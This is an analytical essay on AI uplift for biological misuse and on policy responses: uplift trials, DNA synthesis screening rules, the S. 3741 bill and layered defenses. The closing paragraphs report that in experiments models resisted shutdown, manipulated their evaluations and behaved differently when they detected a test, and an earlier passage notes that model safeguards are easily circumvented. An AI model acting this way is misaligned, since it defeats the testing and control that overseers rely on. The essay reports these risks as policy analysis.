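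The Massachusetts trial offers some support. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM, presumably because it is easier to copy a technique after seeing it. People who used the LLMs more did no better at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, the LLM users grew less confident that the models were helping, while the other group increasingly thought an LLM would have helped.

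But the same trial also weakens the objection. Growing cells was supposed to be hard for novices because it depends on sterile technique and visual judgment, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. More than half of the internet-only group succeeded anyway. Apparently, novices can learn some tacit knowledge from videos and several weeks of practice.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks and found another explanation for some of the failures. One task began with choosing components, which participants could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the LLM group as having chosen correctly, and only 12 of them finished the task, so hands-on skill looked like the main obstacle. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had requested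 both right and wrong components and then used the wrong ones, and that only 29 had a combination and a method that could have worked. The success rate at the hands-on stage was therefore perhaps 12 out of 29 (41 percent) rather than 12 out of 56 (21 percent).

The 41 percent figure may be too high for novices in general, since those who chose correctly may also have been more careful workers. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know whether the others would have failed in the laboratory. But developers do fix bad advice, and they report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that the 2025 models made. The newer models also give better answers to badly written questions, which novices tend to ask. These improvements are strong evidence that the 2025 result is not a permanent fact about laboratory work.

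Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, object to putting every kind of skill under one name. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, while diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They point to community labs and the thousands of students who learn laboratory skills every year, and argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills.

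Their breakdown of skills is persuasive, but that last premise is harder to assess, and a public essay could hardly prove it without becoming dangerous itself. Most of the people in their examples had teachers, working equipment and colleagues. The trial participants had no teacher but did have a stocked laboratory, and Hong and colleagues left out acquiring materials, setting up a facility and joining the steps into one continuous project. Someone working alone would have to do all of these things, and any of them might prove too difficult.

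The objection therefore still holds, but in a narrower form. Inexperience with basic techniques is a weak barrier that was already eroding before chatbots, and better models are removing the errors that held novices back in 2025. Expert judgment, materials and the organization of a long project remain stronger barriers, at least until automation takes over more of the work. Developers are beginning to test for such automation. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an evaluation of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out on its own.

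Forecasters also expect the other barriers to matter. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the Massachusetts trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The same forecasters had overestimated the uplift in the actual trial, so this estimate is only a considered guess.

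### Intent and capability

Lim's emphasis on intent continues the argument of his dissertation and is a fair correction to a debate mostly about benchmark scores.

A policymaker's difficulty is that capability is much easier to observe. A company can test its model on volunteers before release, but it can't test the intentions of everyone who will use it. Screening for intent runs into arithmetic as well. Suppose that 100 of a service's 100 million users want to do serious biological harm, and that a detector catches 99 percent of them while wrongly flagging only 0.1 percent of everyone else. It would flag 99 dangerous people and about 100,000 harmless ones, so only about one alert in a thousand would be real. (These numbers are invented, but any rare intention produces the same problem.)

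Even a close look at one user may not show whether their project is legitimate. Anthropic's five cases involved scientists, and a scientist with a legitimate project may ask much the same questions as one without.

Intent is a better guide to governments. Lim recommends watching military doctrine, strategy and norms, which leave traces that analysts can study over years. Governments are also easier to deter than individuals. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes a policy analysis that relies on cutting off information and materials, rather than on deterrence, to stop lone attackers.

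Lim's principle is therefore most useful for amplification, where the actors are few and partly visible. It is least useful for diffusion, where policymakers have to work mainly on capability and access and can't wait for signs of intent. Oliver Stephenson of FAS, who wrote the remaining background paper, notes that developers cannot withdraw a model once they have released its weights, the numbers that let anyone run it. Someone who has no harmful intent when they download a model can keep the copy and decide to misuse it later.

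## Policy proposals of 2026: layered defenses and reform of US oversight

If nobody can recall a released model, some of the protection has to come from outside it. The experts at the 2025 roundtable therefore favored layered defense, which uses several independent safeguards so that if one fails, the others can still prevent harm. The Federation of American Scientists turned their discussion into five policy options in its January 2026 report.

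It is hard to tell how much Lim contributed to the options. FAS credits him and three colleagues with contributing to the event and the report, but names no author for the options, which came from the discussion and later analysis. FAS offers them "for discussion purposes" and notes that including an option does not imply that any participant endorses it.

### Three layers, five options

The participants sorted safeguards by how early they act. Upstream safeguards limit what AI models will answer and who can use them. Midstream safeguards apply to the companies and supply chains that turn a design into physical material, such as makers of custom DNA. Downstream safeguards detect an outbreak and reduce its effects.

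The main upstream option is risk-tiered "managed access". An AI developer would give most users ordinary help but require more checks before unlocking riskier biological capabilities. It would also log use and look for unusual patterns. Stephenson's background paper shows why this can't be the only layer. People can easily get around many models' safeguards, he wrote, and stricter refusals make a model less useful by also blocking harmless questions. Managed access also has no effect on a downloaded copy or on a developer that doesn't adopt it. Checking credentials would do little to stop a trained scientist with bad intentions.

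Two more options would produce evidence. The government would run a rapid, continuing program to measure how much AI helps people with biological tasks, and Congress would fund a longer research agenda of cheaper benchmarks and real-world studies. Participants suggested publishing the general findings and sharing sensitive details through protected channels. Neither option imposes restrictions, so their value depends on how officials respond to a bad result, and FAS sets no threshold at which a result should lead to action. The tests quick enough to keep up with new models also tend to reveal the least about laboratory work.

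None of the five options is mainly about the downstream layer, even though the participants stressed that monitoring and incident response were underdeveloped. They also warned that such systems can fail, citing BioWatch, a federal program that monitors the air in American cities for biological agents. It often raised false alarms over naturally occurring microbes, and people stopped trusting it. Even a good detector would only limit the damage, since it goes off after the release. Still, Lim's former colleagues at the Council on Strategic Risks had spent years arguing for this layer.

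### Screening DNA orders

Participants thought the most practical safeguards were those just outside the AI model, and DNA synthesis screening is the clearest example. A dangerous design on a computer harms nobody until someone makes it, and many laboratories order their DNA from specialized companies. These companies can compare an order with a database of sequences from known pathogens and toxins, and check that the customer is real and has a legitimate purpose. If an order looks suspicious, they can ask questions or call the authorities, so screening can expose an attempt as well as block it.

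The price of DNA synthesis used to provide some protection. Stephenson reports that it has fallen from around $10 per base pair (the unit of DNA length) in 2000 to less than 10 cents now, although the decline has largely leveled off.

American companies have screened orders voluntarily and unevenly. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Congress Must Act to Secure U.S. Biotechnology*, Twist Bioscience checks every order, some companies take partial measures, and others do not screen at all. Careful companies bear a cost that their competitors avoid, and a customer they turn away may find a less careful supplier.

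On November 5, 2026, the White House replaced the government's 2024 framework with a stricter policy, which Hayley Severance and Jake Jordan explain in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* When the policy takes full effect in October 2027, anyone who receives federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must use screening tools verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. A violation can make a researcher ineligible for federal funding for up to five years and can count against the whole institution.

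The policy still applies only to buyers with federal money. It does not cover private companies, individuals or community labs that run on membership fees, so it misses most of the people Lim's dissertation was about.

Screening relies on resemblance to known threats, a weakness that enforcement can't fix. Stephenson warns that AI may increasingly be able to design harmful sequences that don't resemble any known threat. Companies would then have to predict what a sequence does, which is a much harder scientific problem. Screening also doesn't affect a researcher who already has legitimate access to a dangerous organism.

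### The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act

Covering every buyer would take an act of Congress. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican from Arkansas, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota, introduced such a bill, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741), on January 29, 2026. It would give the Secretary of Commerce one year to write binding rules for every company that sells synthetic DNA, or the machines that make it, to people in the United States, regardless of who pays.

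Companies would have to screen orders against a federal list of "sequences of concern" and verify their customers' identity and legitimacy. They would also share information, with privacy protections, to help detect suspicious orders split among several suppliers. Auditors would check their work, partly through adversarial tests at random intervals. A court could order an individual who broke the rules to pay up to $500,000 and a company up to $750,000. To limit the burden, the bill allows faster review for established institutions and exempts clearly harmless products from customer checks. Commerce would update the rules at least every two years, and NIST would research models that predict a sequence's function, which might eventually help with the resemblance problem.

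Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American market requirements may also spread screening to other countries without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want American customers.

The Office of Senator Tom Cotton lists endorsements from Twist and Integrated DNA Technologies, which both make DNA. Their support is good evidence that the rules are workable but weaker evidence that they are strict enough, since a company that already screens gains when its competitors have to pay for screening too.

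By mid-November 2026, Congress had passed neither S. 3741 nor a related House bill, H.R. 10197. Severance and Jordan urged the sponsors to merge the two bills and aim for passage early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

Most of the bill is about DNA screening, but *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step* (Evans, Lim and Jeffery, 2026) concentrates on a section that would give the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy 90 days to assess federal oversight of biosafety and biosecurity and to plan improvements. The office would establish which agencies hold which powers, whether they use them effectively, and where the powers overlap or leave gaps. It would also have to ask industry and universities where they have trouble complying. Congress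 would then receive a report on whether a single body should hold some of these powers, and whether that body needs to be new.

Lim and his two FAS colleagues call 90 days "ambitious" but support the deadline. They argue that the government has spent half a century patching problems as they arose and built "a culture of compliance, not curiosity". After the anthrax letters and several controversial experiments, for example, officials tightened the rules on dangerous pathogens and wrote new policies on dual-use research, but they rarely evaluated the policies or applied them consistently. The three write that some of the measures would not have prevented the incidents that led to them.

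The article is too short to prove such a serious charge, and Evans, Lim and Jeffery don't identify the measures that would have failed. DNA screening also depends on compliance, since one supplier that ignores the rules can undo much of the others' work. Their contrast makes more sense as a demand that officials test rules as well as enforce them. Lim and Popescu had already asked for this in 2023, and the bill would create a "governance sandbox" at NIST where officials and outside experts could try out new forms of oversight.

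### One agency or many?

Evans, Lim and Jeffery say that the review could lead to "a central oversight hub", but they don't describe one. The idea goes back to the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, a bipartisan body of eleven commissioners, four of them sitting members of Congress. In April 2025 the commission unanimously recommended a consolidated, dedicated institution for overseeing biotechnology. (Evans was working for the commission in 2025.)

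A separate briefing paper from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) makes the fullest case for this proposal. The paper lists Evans as its contact and doesn't mention Lim. FAS argues that each agency notices only the problems that its existing tools can address. The National Institutes of Health, for example, can impose its safety guidelines only on institutions with federal funding. The Federal Select Agent Program controls a short list of deadly pathogens, and scientists who don't use any of them may conclude that their work raises no security concerns. When a new technology fits none of the existing programs, the White House has no agency to give the problem to.

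FAS wants an institution that identifies a concern before choosing a tool to address it, covers private as well as federally funded work, and has the power to create new kinds of oversight. The institution would test each new form of oversight before full use, see it through to implementation, and keep revising it. FAS claims that such an agency would have introduced DNA screening within 18 months instead of two decades. This claim is speculative, and it assumes that Congress and industry would have agreed much sooner if a single office had been in charge.

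There are good reasons to hesitate before consolidating oversight in one agency. Layered defense protects against a single failure because the other layers remain, whereas a single agency could make the same mistake everywhere at once. A single regulator may also be easier for industry to influence. Hopkins lists regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it oversees, among the risks for DNA screening policy. Reorganizations are slow, too, and they distract the staff who watch for threats. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States merged all or part of 22 agencies into the Department of Homeland Security, which ran the troubled BioWatch program. BioWatch's troubles don't prove that the merger was a mistake, but they show that consolidation doesn't guarantee competence.

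FAS partly answers this objection by describing its requirements as functions that an institution must perform, leaving open where in government the institution would sit. It also wants to protect the process of identifying concerns from undue influence by any one sector. A lead office with the power to assign problems, build new tools and check results could do much of this while specialists in agriculture, health and export controls stayed where they are. That looks like the better choice, because the FAS argument is most convincing about problems that no agency is responsible for, and less convincing as a reason to merge programs that already work.

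### Three views of AI's future

In May 2026 the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) and the Future of Life Institute completed an 18-month project on AI and global risk, which covered nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and military AI as well as biology. Lim's part is clearest in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a short FAS briefing book that he wrote with Andrew Reddie and Stephenson. The full FAS report, *Converging Risks* (2026), does not list individual authors in its opening pages. It lists Lim as project leader, Reddie as an adviser and Stephenson as a member of the core team, and thanks more than 300 workshop participants. Lim therefore shares responsibility for the report, but these credits don't show which passages he wrote.

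Both publications start from a disagreement about what kind of technology AI is. *Converging Risks* names three views:

- **Mirage:** AI is overhyped, like cryptocurrency or the earlier AI booms that ended in disappointment. The main dangers are fraud, wasted investment, premature use and distracted policymakers.
- **Normal technology:** AI is powerful in the way that steam and electricity were, and its effects will arrive over decades as institutions adapt. The dangers include unreliable systems, people who trust them too much, and the spread of capabilities to less skilled actors.
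- **Autonomous power:** AI may soon far exceed human abilities and act on goals of its own. The dangers are loss of control and extreme concentrations of power.

People with different views of AI may interpret the same high score on a virology test as an overstatement of the model's ability, a sign that AI can give a novice better help, or an early sign of systems that won't need the novice. FAS works mainly with the normal technology and autonomous power views because they make the global risks easiest to see. Recent evidence supports that choice, since newer models have already overcome some of the limits that proponents of the mirage view expect to last.

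To bring such assumptions into the open, FAS suggests that policymakers ask five questions about any proposal:

1. Who or what is the relevant actor: people, people working with AI, or AI systems themselves?
2. What evidence, arguments and historical comparisons does the proposal rely on?
3. What kind of risk or opportunity is it about?
4. What evidence would support or challenge it?
5. Will that evidence arrive in time to change course?

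DNA screening is meant to stop human customers from deliberately misusing synthetic DNA. The case for it is that designs have to be physically made somewhere. If screeners regularly missed AI-designed sequences in tests, that would be strong evidence against current methods, and the audits in S. 3741 could reveal it fairly early. Problems with managed access would take longer to detect, because uplift studies lag behind new models.

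The recommendations in *Converging Risks* have a foundation and five pillars. The foundation is government capacity. FAS wants a larger staff for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, along with a reserve of experts for crises and trusted channels to AI companies. The pillars are:

- better testing, with early warning of dangerous capabilities;
- controls on the models themselves, such as security, access limits and incident reporting;
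- independent review and human control where institutions use AI for high-stakes work, including biological design;
- an advantage for defenders, partly by delaying wide access to capabilities that mostly help attackers;
- resilience, including public health plans, for when prevention fails.

The briefing book has six recommendations instead of five pillars, mainly because it treats early warning separately. The resilience pillar includes the downstream measures missing from the January options.

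### Risk as a product

FAS organizes these measures with a formula that is common in national security work:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

Threat refers to the actors who might cause harm, and FAS splits it into intent and capability, which Lim also stressed in his 2025 paper. Vulnerability refers to the weaknesses that let a threat through, and consequence refers to the harm that follows. In one of the report's examples, vaccination greatly reduced the risk from polio although the virus still exists.

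Modest measures can be worth combining, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that a country has a 10 percent chance each year of a serious attempt at a biological attack, that an attempt has a 20 percent chance of getting past every safeguard, and that a successful attack kills 10,000 people. The expected loss is 0.10 × 0.20 × 10,000, or 200 deaths a year. Now suppose that managed access discourages some attempts, DNA screening stops more of the others, and faster treatment saves lives, so that each factor falls by 30 percent. The expected loss becomes 0.07 × 0.14 × 7,000, or about 69 deaths a year, which is a reduction of 66 percent, compared with 30 percent from any one measure alone.

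This calculation assumes that each factor stays the same when another changes. FAS itself warns against taking the formula literally, because attackers adapt and weaknesses shift in response to defenses. Better safeguards can persuade an attacker not to try, which is called deterrence by denial, so reducing vulnerability can also reduce the threat. But an attacker may instead look for a route that the defender neglected, and much of the improvement is then lost.

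The factors can also rise together. In the example, the 10 and 20 percent might be averages over two equally likely futures. In the first, AI gives attackers little help, so the chance of an attempt is 2 percent and its chance of getting through is 5 percent. In the second, AI helps them a lot, and the figures are 18 and 35 percent. The expected losses are 10 deaths a year in the first future and 630 in the second, which average 320 rather than 200. Multiplying the averages gave too low an answer because attempts are most likely in the future where safeguards are weakest. AI could easily produce this pattern, since one model might both lead more people to try and help them succeed.

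The formula, threat equals intent times capability, fits worst when the AI system is itself the threat. Read literally, it puts the risk at zero when no human intends harm. But people who take the autonomous power view worry that a system could pursue an innocent goal by harmful means, such as acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown. In some controlled experiments, models have manipulated the conditions of their evaluation or resisted shutdown. Critics reply that the settings were artificial and may have encouraged this behavior.

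In such a case, weak oversight is a vulnerability that also allows the AI system to become a threat, so a single flaw increases both threat and vulnerability. Testing also becomes less reliable, because some models behave differently when they detect a test. If the same system also screened DNA orders or looked for signs of an outbreak, its failure could weaken several layers of defense at once.
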